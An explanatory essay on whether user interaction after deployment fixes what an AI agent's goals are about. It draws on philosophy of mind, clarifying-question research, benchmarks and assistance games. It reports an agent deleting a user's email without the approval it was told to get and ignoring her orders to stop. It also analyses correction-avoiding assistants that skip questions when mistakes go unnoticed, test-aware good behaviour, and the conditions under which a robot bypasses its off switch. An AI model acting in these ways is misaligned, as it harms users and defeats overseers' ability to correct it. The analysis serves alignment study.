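# Whether clarification and interaction after deployment narrow what an AI system's goals are about

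## What goal content is, and four things interaction can do

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that does tasks for people by taking actions such as sending messages, editing files or buying things. Developers train the model and then release it, and the period of use after release is its deployment. During deployment, people continue to shape the system by answering its questions, correcting it and rating its work, and developers sometimes train the model again on those ratings. AI alignment is the field concerned with getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. One hope in the field is that these interactions will bring a system's goals closer to what people intend. This hope raises an older question from the philosophy of mind about what makes a goal about one thing and not another.

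### The email assistant

A user tells her email assistant to "clear out the unimportant mail". She is the assistant's principal, the person whose wishes it should serve. She means newsletters and shop promotions, and she would be angry to lose a letter from her landlord. The instruction's *request content* is what she means by it.

*Goal content* is distinct from request content. It is what a system's own goal is about, meaning the condition that would count as achieving that goal. The assistant's goal might be to serve the user's wishes or to avoid her corrections. Either goal gives it a reason to find out what she means by "unimportant", so it could learn the request content perfectly under both, and it would usually act the same way too. Its conduct could differ when, for example, a letter from an old friend lands among the promotions and she would want to keep it but will never miss it.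 Deleting the letter would go against her wishes without leading her to correct the assistant.

Something close to this happened in February 2026, when Summer Yue, who works on safety and alignment at Meta, let an autonomous agent called OpenClaw go through her inbox. Yue had told it to suggest deletions and wait for her approval. Goldman reported in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (2026) that it deleted her mail without asking. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* puts the loss at hundreds of messages and gives Yue's explanation. She said the agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software compresses a conversation that has grown too long, and her instruction was lost. A screenshot on Simon Willison's weblog shows her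 ordering the agent to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 p.m. while its commands kept running.

Yue's request was clear, but it is harder to tell from the episode what the agent's goal was. An agent that served her wishes but had lost one crucial sentence might have started deleting as OpenClaw did, and so might an agent whose goal was an empty inbox. Even the unheeded orders to stop are consistent with the first kind of agent, if they didn't reach the model while its commands were running.

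Philosophers disagree about whether such a program has goals at all. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), take desires to require both internal representations and stable dispositions to act. They find strong evidence that language models have the representations but inconclusive evidence that they have the dispositions. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, uses "goal" more broadly. Even a thermostat plausibly has the goal that the temperature be 70 degrees, and saying so doesn't require thinking it has a mind. This broad usage is enough for asking what a goal is about.

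### Underdetermination and indeterminacy

Suppose the assistant has worked for a year and its whole record fits both goals. There may still be a fact about which goal it has, for example in its trained parameters, that the record doesn't show. This is called *underdetermination*, where the available evidence fits several answers, though one of them may be correct. Or there may be no fact anywhere that makes one answer correct, which is called *indeterminacy*. More evidence can resolve underdetermination but not indeterminacy, because with indeterminacy there is no correct answer to find.

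Either condition can apply to the user's request. If she firmly wants to keep receipts for anything under warranty and forgot to mention it, the assistant faces underdetermination and should ask. If she has never thought about receipts, and nothing in her habits or values favors either choice, then nothing she meant covers them, and her answer to the assistant's question will be more a decision than a report of what she already wanted.

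The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* recounts how the philosopher W. V. O. Quine and the linguist Noam Chomsky argued over this distinction in 1968. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. Both "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" fit everything the speaker accepts or rejects. Chomsky objected that any body of scientific data also fits several theories, yet nobody concludes that there are no facts about tables. Quine replied that translation has a further problem, because even a theory of nature that settled every physical fact would not decide between the rival translations, and no other fact could make one of them correct. His argument depends on which facts count, though, and for translation he counted only observable behavior. Saul Kripke raised a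 similar puzzle about whether a person's past sums show that she means plus or a deviant rule, quus.

Some indeterminacy is harmless. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe someone who gets to the office and says he left his keycard at home. There may be no answer to whether he believes it is on the bed, in a coat pocket, or on some flat surface, and nobody is worse off if there isn't. They suspect that the beliefs and goals of AI systems are indeterminate in the same way, with several attributions predicting the same behavior in every situation that matters and possibly no ground truth about which is correct. Serving wishes and avoiding corrections are a more troubling pair because they lead to different actions in some situations that matter.

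### Weights, context and memory

An interaction can leave a trace in three places. The *weights* are the model's trained parameters, which *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes as a static artifact that one developer makes and millions of users share. The *context* is the current conversation plus anything else the software gives the model, and it is gone when the session ends. *Memory* is the notes that the software stores outside the model and later puts back into the context.

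Deployment affects the weights, context and memory differently. The weights change only if a developer trains the model again, while the context changes with every message. Memory changes whenever the agent or its user edits a note, and it has become the usual place for lasting change. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) explains that adding a fact to the weights requires a round of training, and that the fact is then hard to find or delete. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes an agent that learns from feedback in deployment with its weights frozen, by keeping a curated store of notes. But *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (October 2026) still finds that agents cannot reliably improve from experience over long deployments.

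A note also has no effect until the software retrieves it. Zhou and colleagues point out that if retrieval misses the right record, the system behaves as though the record had never been stored. Yue's instruction was in the context and was lost from it. Afterwards, the agent told her it had written the rule into its memory.

### The four effects

An interaction can inform a system, alter its dispositions, help determine what its goal is about, or give observers evidence about that goal, and each effect has its own test.

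| Effect of the interaction | Test |
|---|---|
| It informs the system | Had the user meant something else and said so, would the system now hold different information about what she meant? |
| It alters the system's dispositions | Give the system exactly the same inputs before and after. Does it tend to act differently? |
| It helps fix what the goal is about | Without the interaction, would the goal have had a different content, or no definite content between the candidates? |
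| It gives observers evidence about the goal | Is the exchange more likely if the system has one candidate goal than if it has another? |

Researchers can sometimes run the test for information directly by training a small classifier, called a probe, to read a fact off the model's internal activity. In one study that Goldstein and Levinstein discuss, researchers trained a language model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, and probes then identified each square as black, white or blank with an error rate of 1.7 percent. A similar probe might show whether the email assistant registers that the landlord's mail matters.

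In the test for dispositions, "the same inputs" must include the conversation so far and any notes in it. Otherwise every remark would count as changing the system's dispositions, because people and programs respond differently to different remarks.

The strength of an observation as evidence depends on the ratio of its probabilities under the competing candidates. Suppose an assistant that serves her wishes would ask about the landlord's letter nine times in ten. If an assistant that avoids corrections would also ask nine times in ten, seeing the question doesn't change an observer's odds. If it would ask only three times in ten, one question triples the odds in favor of serving her wishes. An interaction produces *evidential narrowing* when it rules out candidates for someone trying to find out which one holds.

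Narrowing is *constitutive* when an interaction helps make the goal have one content rather than another. The interaction may do this by leaving a trace on which the content depends, such as a change in the weights, or it may itself be one of the facts that fix the content. To tell which, we can imagine a duplicate assistant with identical weights, context and memory that came about without the exchange. If the duplicate's goal has the same content, the interaction mattered only through its trace. An experiment alone can't settle this comparison, because the outcome depends on a theory of what fixes content.

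One exchange can have any of the four effects without the others. Suppose the user mentions that mail from her daughter's school matters. A model with fixed weights adds this to its context and keeps the school's mail, as it would under either goal, so she has only informed it. Suppose instead that a developer retrains the assistant overnight on ratings that happen to favor short replies. The assistant's disposition changes, because it becomes terser, but it learns nothing about anyone's mail. Its goal may be unchanged, and terse replies fit both candidate goals equally well. An auditor could get evidence alone by running a copy of the assistant on an invented inbox with an old friend's letter among the promotions, checking whether the copy deletes the letter, and then erasing the copy.

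An exchange could fix what a goal is about without having any of the other effects only if all its traces had disappeared and past history counted toward content whether or not it left a mark. The assistant would then know nothing new, act no differently and reveal nothing to an observer. Chalmers mentions teleological theories, which base content on the environment where a system evolved or learned. Donald Davidson's idea of triangulation, on which definite thought requires two creatures responding to each other and to a common object, also gives history a role. If all such theories are wrong, an exchange can fix content only through the traces it leaves.

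### A thermostat, a chat model, a note-keeper and a retrained model

Suppose someone turns a thermostat down from 70 degrees to 65. Its dispositions have changed, because it no longer switches the heating on at 67 degrees. Its goal, if it has one, has also changed, because the setting determines which temperature the goal is about. It is less clear whether the thermostat has been informed. Its only setting reflects what the person wanted but is also its goal, so it cannot represent what she wants while aiming at something else.

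An observer who sees a thermostat's dial learns the set temperature, but not whether the goal is about the room, the air at the sensor, or the bend of a metal strip. Turning the dial does not settle that either. Daniel Dennett made the related point in *True Believers* (1981) that someone could wire the same device to a refrigerator and it would keep working without any internal change. Connecting it to more of the world, with more kinds of input and output, would narrow what its goal is about more than any number of resets.

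With a chat model whose weights are fixed, the user's remark about her landlord informs the model through the context. The same conversation fed in again would produce the same distribution of replies, so the model's dispositions have not changed. If its goal depends on the weights alone, its goal has not changed either. This conclusion assumes that the model is what has the goal. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that a user talks to a virtual entity tied to the memory thread of one conversation, rather than to the model. The remark becomes part of that entity, changes how it will respond to the next message, and may change its goal.

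Where the system ends becomes a practical question once an agent keeps notes. After the inbox episode, the OpenClaw agent said that from then on it would show its plan and get approval before acting. A stored rule of that kind changes the agent's dispositions from one session to the next if the notes count as part of the agent, but is just another input if only the model counts. Anyone can read the file, which is a real advantage over weights. Still, the note is very weak evidence about the agent's goal, because an agent that served Yue's wishes would have written that rule, and so would one that wanted no more angry messages.

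Retraining a model on its users' ratings changes its weights, making it more disposed to give the kind of reply that scores well. The model doesn't need to represent what any particular user meant for this to happen. If content depends on weights, such training can also help determine what the goal is about. But a user gives the same good rating whether the assistant served her wishes or failed her in a way she didn't notice, so the training can change the goal without settling which of the two candidates it is about.

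### What behavior alone leaves open

Observers mostly have to infer a system's goals from its behavior. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) formalizes the limits of this inference. Any test presents a finite set of interaction histories. Each hypothesis about the system's goals implies a policy, which assigns a probability to every action given the history so far and any cues about whether the system is being tested. If two hypotheses imply the same policy on every history in the test, they give every possible result the same probability, so the results cannot distinguish them. Such hypotheses form an indistinguishability class. In one example, two reward functions, which assign numerical scores to outcomes or steps, agree on every state and action the test covers but disagree elsewhere. Harder tests shrink the class, but under Santos-Grueiro's assumptions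 they never reduce it to a single hypothesis.

The theorem is a modest result, because its conclusion follows almost at once from the assumption that a rival hypothesis exists which matches inside the test and diverges outside it. Santos-Grueiro grants that the ingredients are standard and that a narrower range of hypotheses could escape the result. Cues about testing make such rivals believable, since an assistant that can tell a test inbox from a real one could behave well only in the test. Yue's experience shows that a gap can also open when the assistant isn't exploiting such cues. Weeks of good conduct on a small inbox served as the test, and the real inbox fell outside it only because it was bigger.

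Goals are also hard to isolate because behaviour depends on beliefs too. If the assistant deletes the landlord's letter, it may have been trying to do what she wanted and mistaken the letter for junk, or it may have known the letter was important and cared only about finishing. Smith and colleagues note that an observer of an animal can start from a good guess about its drives (food, escape, mating) and infer its beliefs from there. With a language model, both are unknown, which leaves the attribution "very underdetermined". *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) makes a similar point about beliefs alone: different models of the world can fit the same behaviour but lead to different actions in a new setting.

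Behavior can even suggest a goal where there is none. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) gives the example of a mouse wandering at random through a grid that contains no cheese. Its steps look no different from a search for cheese. If goals are defined by behavior alone, without further conditions, any agent counts as pursuing everything it cannot influence.

### Lewis's interpreter and Davidson's

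In the 1970s, Davidson and David Lewis gave different answers to whether anything other than behavior could break such ties. Both were writing about "radical interpretation", the task of working out from scratch what someone believes, wants and means. Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagines an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man named Karl: the particles he consists of, the causal relations among his parts, what he would do if things were different, and his whole physical history. The interpreter has to derive Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings from these facts. Lewis meant this to dramatize the question "how do the facts determine these facts?", not to offer a practical method. He connects the two sets of facts through general principles. For instance, Karl's desires should give him good reasons for what he does, and they should be desires that someone with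 his upbringing could understandably have.

In Chalmers's simplified contrast between Davidson and Lewis, Davidson's interpreter may use only behavior. Lewis himself described Davidson's problem more narrowly, as starting from Karl's beliefs, expressed in Karl's own language, and working out what his sentences mean. Chalmers's contrast still matters for AI, because the inside of an AI system can be inspected in a way that no brain can. Chalmers proposes a computational version of Lewis's project that starts from a network's structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history. Developers can have nearly all of those facts, but they lack a complete theory for deriving the contents from them.

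Two assistants could act alike in every possible situation but work differently inside. On Lewis's view their goals could differ, and those goals would be underdetermined for someone who watched only their conduct. If behavior is all there is to go on in principle, no fact could make their goals differ, and the choice between rival descriptions is indeterminate. Davidson was untroubled by this indeterminacy, which, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he compared to measuring one temperature in Fahrenheit or centigrade. On both views, a finite set of tests can leave rival descriptions underdetermined, since a test that nobody has run might still separate them. The views differ on how an exchange with a user could help fix a goal. If only behavior counts, the exchange must change what the assistant does or would do. If every physical fact counts, a change in the weights that never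 affects conduct might be enough, and so might the mere fact that the exchange took place.

Lewis doubted that two interpretations could both satisfy every principle perfectly and still disagree about what Karl wants. But he accepted that the full set of facts would not always yield one answer, because sometimes no interpretation fits perfectly and several compromises fit about equally well. He suggested the confused desires of a compulsive thief as a possible case. An assistant whose training rewarded it both for serving people and for escaping their complaints might be another.

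## Clarifying questions as evidence of what a user wants

The simplest way for the email assistant to find out what its user means by "unimportant mail" is to ask her. A clarifying question is one that a system asks its principal to choose between readings of what she wants, and her answer is evidence about the request content. Decision theorists worked out how to calculate the value of such evidence in the 1960s, and in 2026 several research groups built that calculation into language-model agents. The resulting gains are limited to knowing what the user wants.

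### What an answer is worth

Suppose the assistant thinks the user's instruction could mean newsletters only (probability 0.5), everything over a year old (0.3), or everything from senders she doesn't know (0.2). Acting on the right reading earns 10 points, and acting on a wrong one loses 10. Each question subtracts 1 point because it takes her time and attention.

If the assistant acts at once, it should choose the action with the highest expected value given its current probabilities, b:

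V(b) = maxₐ Σ b(θ) · U(θ, a)

Here θ is a reading, a is an action, and U(θ, a) is what the action is worth if that reading is right. If the assistant asks a question first, each possible answer y leads to new probabilities b′ by Bayes' rule. It multiplies each reading's probability by the chance that she would give that answer if the reading were right, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. It can't know in advance which answer it will get, so it averages over them, then subtracts the value of acting at once and the question's cost c:

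Net value of the question = Σ p(y) · V(b′) − V(b) − c

In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), an agent asks the question with the highest net value and acts as soon as no question has a positive net value.

In the email example, the best action without asking is to delete the newsletters. This is right half the time and wrong half the time, so its expected value is 0. Acting on the other two readings has expected values of −4 and −6.

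Suppose the assistant asks whether to remove last month's shop receipts. They aren't newsletters or a year old, but they come from addresses she doesn't know, so she will say yes only if she meant the third reading. A yes has probability 0.2 and makes the right action certain, which is worth 10. A no has probability 0.8. It raises the probability of the newsletter reading to 0.625 and of the old-mail reading to 0.375, and the best action then has an expected value of 2.5. The expected value of asking is therefore 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 4, or 3 after subtracting 1 for the question.

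It is better to ask about a two-year-old letter from a friend. The user will say to delete it only if she means all old mail, which has probability 0.3. If she says no, the probability that she means newsletters is about 0.71, the probability that she means mail from unknown senders is about 0.29, and the best action is worth about 4.3. The expected value is therefore 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4.3, or about 6. Subtracting 1 for asking leaves 5, so the assistant should ask about the letter.

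These results depend on the assumptions. If a right action earned only 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, asking about the letter would gain 0.6 points, less than the 1 point deducted for asking, so the assistant should act without asking. If she answers carelessly and gets one reply in ten wrong, the question is worth 3.4 points instead of 5. Looking only one step ahead also undervalues a question that prepares for another. If she says the letter should stay, asking about the receipts then identifies what she wants, and this two-question plan is worth 8.3 points on average. Listing all three readings and asking which she means would be worth 9, provided one of them is right.

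An answer can also be informative without helping the agent decide. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the traveler prefers would tell the agent something about her, but only a question about her arrival deadline could change which flight it books. In most real tasks, nobody can compute the value of an answer exactly. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) handles this by turning each decision into an optimization problem, so that a solver can calculate how much each missing fact could change the best choice.

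### Agents that weigh questions

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, a system that uses a language model to propose several hypotheses about what the user intends and to weight each by how well it fits the conversation so far. The model has to supply these because real instructions don't come with a list of possible readings and their probabilities. To evaluate a question, REVOIR picks one of the hypotheses, has the model reply as a user with that intention would, updates the weights, and scores the best action it could then take. It asks the question only if asking scores higher than acting now.

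REVOIR also allows for the possibility that the user will correct a mistake afterwards. If deleted mail stays in a trash folder for a month, the system may save her effort by acting first and letting her correct it, instead of asking a question.

One test used ADAPT, a set of simulated cooking tasks in which the user has unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Given a few other users' preferences as examples, REVOIR satisfied 56 percent of the preferences of users it had not seen. A model trained specifically to ask questions in these tasks satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions. On ambiguous factual questions, methods that tried only to reduce uncertainty came close to REVOIR in accuracy but needed 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. Ordinary reasoning models did worse, and when Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let them reason for longer, they asked fewer questions,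 apparently because the extra reasoning went into composing an answer. A language model played the user in both tests. On the factual questions, human annotators agreed with its decision to accept or reject an answer in 72 of 89 cases.

REVOIR calculates at the moment of asking and needs no training. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) presents CIGAsk, which instead trains a model to ask well. Suppose a user asks for a company's operating loss carryforward, and the table has one figure for 2018 and another for 2019. The model asks which year, and the user replies. A second model, frozen during training, computes the probability of the right answer with and without the user's reply in the conversation. The reward for the question is the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities. If the reply raises the probability from 0.4 to 0.8, the difference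 is about 0.69, which the training then scales down. A separate bonus teaches the model when to ask by adding 0.3 when it asks about a query that the dataset labels ambiguous, and subtracting 0.3 when it stays silent on such a query or asks about a clear one.

After this training, a model with 7 billion parameters asked clarifying questions in response to 87 percent of the ambiguous queries on a financial dataset and 26 percent of the clear ones. Its answers scored 0.795 on a measure of overlap with the right answer. The same base model scored 0.581 after ordinary fine-tuning on example conversations, and it never asked a clarifying question. GPT-4o simulated the user, whose true intention was included in its prompt.

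The value of a question depends on how well the agent uses the answer, which changes as the agent learns. CLEAT therefore estimates this value by running the agent twice from the same point with the same hidden goal. The agent asks the question in only one of the runs, and the estimate is the difference in outcomes. Huang and colleagues repeat these paired runs throughout training. The method requires an environment that researchers can rewind, so it can't be used with live users.

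### Tests on longer work

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) tested whether clarifying questions help a coding agent fix software bugs, using each project's own tests to check the fixes. They took real bug reports and had GPT-5 rewrite them with some information missing. The agent fixed 22.4 percent of 250 bugs from the incomplete reports without questions, and 41.6 percent from the full reports. To test the effect of questions, they had GPT-5 play the user and answer from the full report. When GPT-5 also asked the questions on the agent's behalf, averaging 5.1 per bug, the agent fixed 35.6 percent. When CLARITI, a much smaller model they trained only to ask questions, asked instead, the agent fixed 36.8 percent with 3.0 questions per bug.

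CLARITI did well with fewer questions partly because 26 percent of them were about what had gone wrong, such as the error message, compared with 10 percent of GPT-5's. Training it to ask questions that users could answer also mattered. Without that part of the training reward, success fell to 24.4 percent, barely better than not asking.

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 285 incomplete versions of tasks in tool use, office work and code repair that take dozens of steps. The researchers removed details about the goal, constraints, inputs or context, then ran agents several times on each version to see whether the omission mattered. An omission was critical if the agents always failed, divergent if their results varied, and benign if they reliably worked out what was missing. Given three attempts at each tool-use task, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at least once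 on every complete task and on 47 percent of the incomplete ones. The latter figure rose to 78 percent when it could question a user played by a language model. On code repair, being able to ask raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 by 22 points but did not help Claude Sonnet 4.5, which asked in only 11 percent of its runs.

Pu and colleagues had another language model sort the faults in these exchanges into seven types:

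- poorly formed questions
- questions about the wrong thing
- failure to use the answer
- asking too much
- asking too little
- asking at the wrong moment
- misreading the reply

The most common problem was poorly formed questions, usually because the agent packed several questions into one. This happened in 97 percent of the runs in which GPT-5.2 asked anything, and GPT-5.2 also asked too much in 38 percent of them. Google's Gemini 3 Flash more often asked too little.

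*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how well agents complete 48 tasks when the goal, context or constraints are ambiguous or missing. An *ambiguous* goal allows several reasonable results, while a *missing* goal specifies none. The study ran five models in four harnesses (the software that manages a model's context and tools), for 20,160 runs in all. Agents succeeded in 76.5 percent of runs with complete instructions, 25.0 percent with ambiguous goals and 12.5 percent with missing goals.

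Nobody answered the agents' questions in AM-Bench. Huang and colleagues estimated the effect of answers by replacing each run that contained a question with the same system's average on the complete task. Success would rise to 31.6 percent for ambiguous goals and 36.6 percent for missing ones, which would make missing goals easier to repair even though they are the worse problem without answers. The estimate is generous because they assumed that one question would recover everything the user left out.

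Missing constraints were much harder to repair. When the instructions left out a constraint, agents finished 77.5 percent of the tasks and broke the constraint every time, and their questions helped by only an estimated 3.2 points. An agent that has lost a constraint may see nothing to ask about, because the task looks complete without it. Yue's lost instruction to wait for her approval was one such constraint.

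### When in a task a question helps

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how the value of an answer changes as work proceeds. They took 84 of the LHAW variants, prevented the agents from asking, and supplied the missing information at fixed fractions of the length of a typical run with full instructions. The table shows the share of cases with at least one success in three attempts.

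| Missing information | Never given | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Given at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, tool use | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Input, tool use | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Goal, code repair | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.83 |

On the tool-use tasks, learning the goal late was almost useless because nearly every early step depends on it. Learning a missing input was less valuable from the start, and its value fell more slowly, because an agent can often find the input by looking around. The abstract's claim that late information is worse than none holds for inputs (0.25 with late information, 0.33 with none), but not for code repair, where learning the goal still helped at the 90 percent mark. Each row is based on fewer than 30 combinations of task and model, so the small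 differences mean little.

Gulati and colleagues also let three models decide whether and when to ask for clarification in 300 office-work sessions with a simulated user. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 percent of its sessions, on average 43 percent of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 percent, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. An email assistant that asked this late would have cleared about half the inbox before asking about the friend's letter.

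### Simulated users and real ones

In the tests of REVOIR, CIGAsk, CLARITI and LHAW, the replies all came from language models that had been given the right answer, which probably inflates the agents' scores. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at customer-service tasks 63.6 percent of the time with human users and up to 77.8 percent with simulated ones, which volunteered everything relevant and never lost patience. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that changing the model that plays the user can move an agent's success rate by as much as 9 points. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, warn that over-helpful simulators can also spoil training, because a model can earn its reward with generic questions if the simulated user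 reveals the goal anyway. They trained their model with a simulated user that answers only specific, relevant questions.

Most of these tests also start from a complete request and delete something, so there is a right answer to recover, but real users may not have one yet. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied the logs of three junior researchers who used an AI research agent for two weeks. The researchers often rephrased a query after seeing the first answer, and in 176 of 203 cases the final version contained information that the first had lacked, most often about the scope of the question. They had presumably meant some of this all along, but they may have decided some of it only after reading the answer, and the logs can't show which is which. The Bayesian calculation assumes that what the user wants is settled before the question is asked. If it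 isn't, the calculation will wrongly treat what she decides when she answers as something she already wanted.

### Why good questions are compatible with many goals

All these tests judge an agent's work against a specification that the experimenters withheld from it. If the agent does better by asking questions, it has recovered missing parts of the request and used them.

An agent that asks such good questions doesn't necessarily want what the user wants. In the formula for the value of a question, b(θ) is what the assistant believes about the user's wishes, and U(θ, a) is what counts as success for the assistant. The user's answer changes only b(θ). In REVOIR, the agent shares the user's reward by assumption. This assumption comes from the assistance game, a model in which a human and a machine share one reward function that only the human knows at the start.

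Suppose instead that the assistant's goal is to avoid her corrections, and that she notices every mistake. A result she leaves alone is worth 0 to it, a result she corrects is worth −20, and each question still takes off 1 point. Acting at once is now worth −10. Asking about the friend's letter first raises this to −4, a gain of 6, or 5 after subtracting the point for the question. The question was worth the same to the assistant that serves her wishes. Every outcome is worth 10 points less than before, and subtracting the same amount from every outcome changes no decision, so the two assistants will ask the same questions in the same order and get the same score.

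The two assistants behave differently if she can miss mistakes. If she would notice only one wrong deletion in ten, a mistake loses the correction-avoiding assistant 2 points on average. Asking about the letter then gains it 0.6 points and loses it 1, so it deletes without asking, while the other assistant still asks. An observer could therefore tell them apart by looking for questions that an assistant skips when it expects nobody to notice a mistake. This test works for this pair but may not work for others, since other rival goals could lead assistants to ask exactly the same questions.

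Asking a clarifying question is evidence against some goals. An assistant that only wanted an empty inbox would delete everything whatever the user said, so her answer would be useless to it. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) gives the general rule that an answer has no positive value as information if it doesn't change the agent's beliefs, its permissions or the value of its options. The paper also notes that a question may still have a social effect, such as politeness. So even the empty-inbox assistant might ask, if asking made the user more willing to leave it running.

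Agents may also ask out of habit, or because of the software around them. CIGAsk's bonus rewards asking whenever a query carries the right label. Pu and colleagues changed one note in Claude Sonnet 4.5's instructions and counted its questions over 300 runs. The model asked 266 questions when the note described a user in a live session, waiting to help, and 124 when it described a busy executive. In AM-Bench, the same five models asked in 26.6 percent of runs in one harness and in 8.5 to 10.7 percent in the other three. If a model's goal depends only on its weights, the goal was the same throughout, and the differences in asking are not evidence about what it was.

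CLARITI shows that training can produce questions as useful as GPT-5's without ever checking whether users get what they want. Its developers had measured beforehand which kinds of information go with successful repairs, but the training reward didn't depend on whether a bug got fixed. It scored questions for being new, varied, answerable and on a useful topic. This doesn't reveal CLARITI's goal, if it has one, because a training reward isn't necessarily the goal a system ends up with. The quality of the questions also isn't evidence of the goal of the system that acted on the answers, since CLARITI only asked the questions and a different model wrote the code.

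An assistant that avoids corrections has a further reason to ask real users questions. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people everyday decisions such as choosing an apartment or planning a trip. Half the participants first answered two clarifying questions from the assistant. Everyone then received three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement stated in the brief. The people who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They spent less time checking, asked for fewer changes, and accepted more recommendations unchanged. Some of this was reasonable, because their recommendations did follow the preferences they had just given. But they also accepted more of the faulty recommendations, especially when the fault was in the part of the decision that a question had covered.

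## Assistance games and uncertainty about human reward

An assistant can ask excellent questions in pursuit of several different goals, so a designer might prefer to choose the goal at the outset and let the machine learn only the details. In an assistance game, which models this arrangement, the machine's goal is to maximize a particular human's reward, but it starts out unsure what that reward is.

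Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) proposed the model in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to fix a problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's reward function from her behavior. If a machine infers from watching someone every morning that she wants coffee, it should help her get coffee rather than try to get coffee for itself. The researchers therefore gave the machine a "fixed objective of optimizing reward for the human", which it pursues better as it learns more about her.

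### How the game works

The game has a set of possible world states. At each step both players see the current state s and choose actions, a_H for the human and a_R for the machine, which the paper calls a robot. The state and the two actions determine the probabilities of the next state. They also determine a reward that both players share:

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

The parameter θ describes what the human cares about. It is drawn at random before play begins, from a distribution that both players know, and stays fixed afterward. Only the human sees its value. Both players try to maximize total reward, with later rewards counting somewhat less. The robot can't observe the reward directly, so it has to choose its actions based on the states and actions it has seen.

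Each human action is therefore evidence about θ, and the robot updates its belief b by Bayes' rule, as the email assistant does with an answer to a question:

b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) · π_H(a_H | s, θ)

Here ∝ means "is proportional to", and the last term is the probability that a human with that θ would take that action in that state. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the robot can play optimally by tracking only this belief and the current state.

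In one of their examples, a human and a robot make office supplies. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. The human goes first and makes two items. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If the robot knows nothing about θ, its average estimate of θ is ½, so 90 of either kind would be worth 45 and the mixture would be worth 50. If it sees her make two staples, and knows that she does this only when θ is below ⅓, its average estimate falls to 1/6. Ninety staples would then be worth 75, so it makes staples.

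The human has a reason to teach, because she gains when the robot does well. If her θ is 0.49, she slightly prefers staples, and making two of them would earn 1.02, against 1.00 for one of each. But two staples would lead the robot to make 90 more, worth 45.9 to her, while one of each would lead it to make the mixture, worth 50. She should therefore make one of each, giving up 0.02 now to gain 4.1 later. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) made larger games of this kind solvable and relaxed the assumption that the human is rational. The humans in its solutions also taught, and the robots earned more by interpreting the humans' actions as teaching.

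The robot likewise has a reason to ask any question whose answer has a value that outweighs the drawbacks of asking. The designer doesn't have to add a separate goal of being curious or cooperative.

### The off switch

Deferring to the human follows in the same way. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off. Acting at once bypasses the human, for example by disabling the switch. Being off has a value of 0.

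Suppose a robot can take an action that is worth +6 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 6 − 0.4 × 10 = −0.4 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot instead waits for a human who knows the action's value and blocks it when it is bad, the average is 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 0 = 3.6. Waiting is therefore better than the next best option, switching off, by 3.6. This gain shrinks toward zero as the robot approaches certainty that the action is good.

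| Probability that the action is good | Act at once | Wait for the human | Gain over the best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −0.4 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 0.90 | 4.4 | 5.4 | 1.0 |
| 0.99 | 5.84 | 5.94 | 0.1 |
| 1.00 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

A robot that is certain about the human's reward has no reason to prefer waiting for her decision, and any chance that she will make a mistake gives it a reason not to wait. If she chooses wrongly 5 percent of the time, waiting is still worth 3.22 in the first row. In the third row, the value of waiting falls to about 5.64, so the robot does better by bypassing her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a driverless car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't give the child an off switch.

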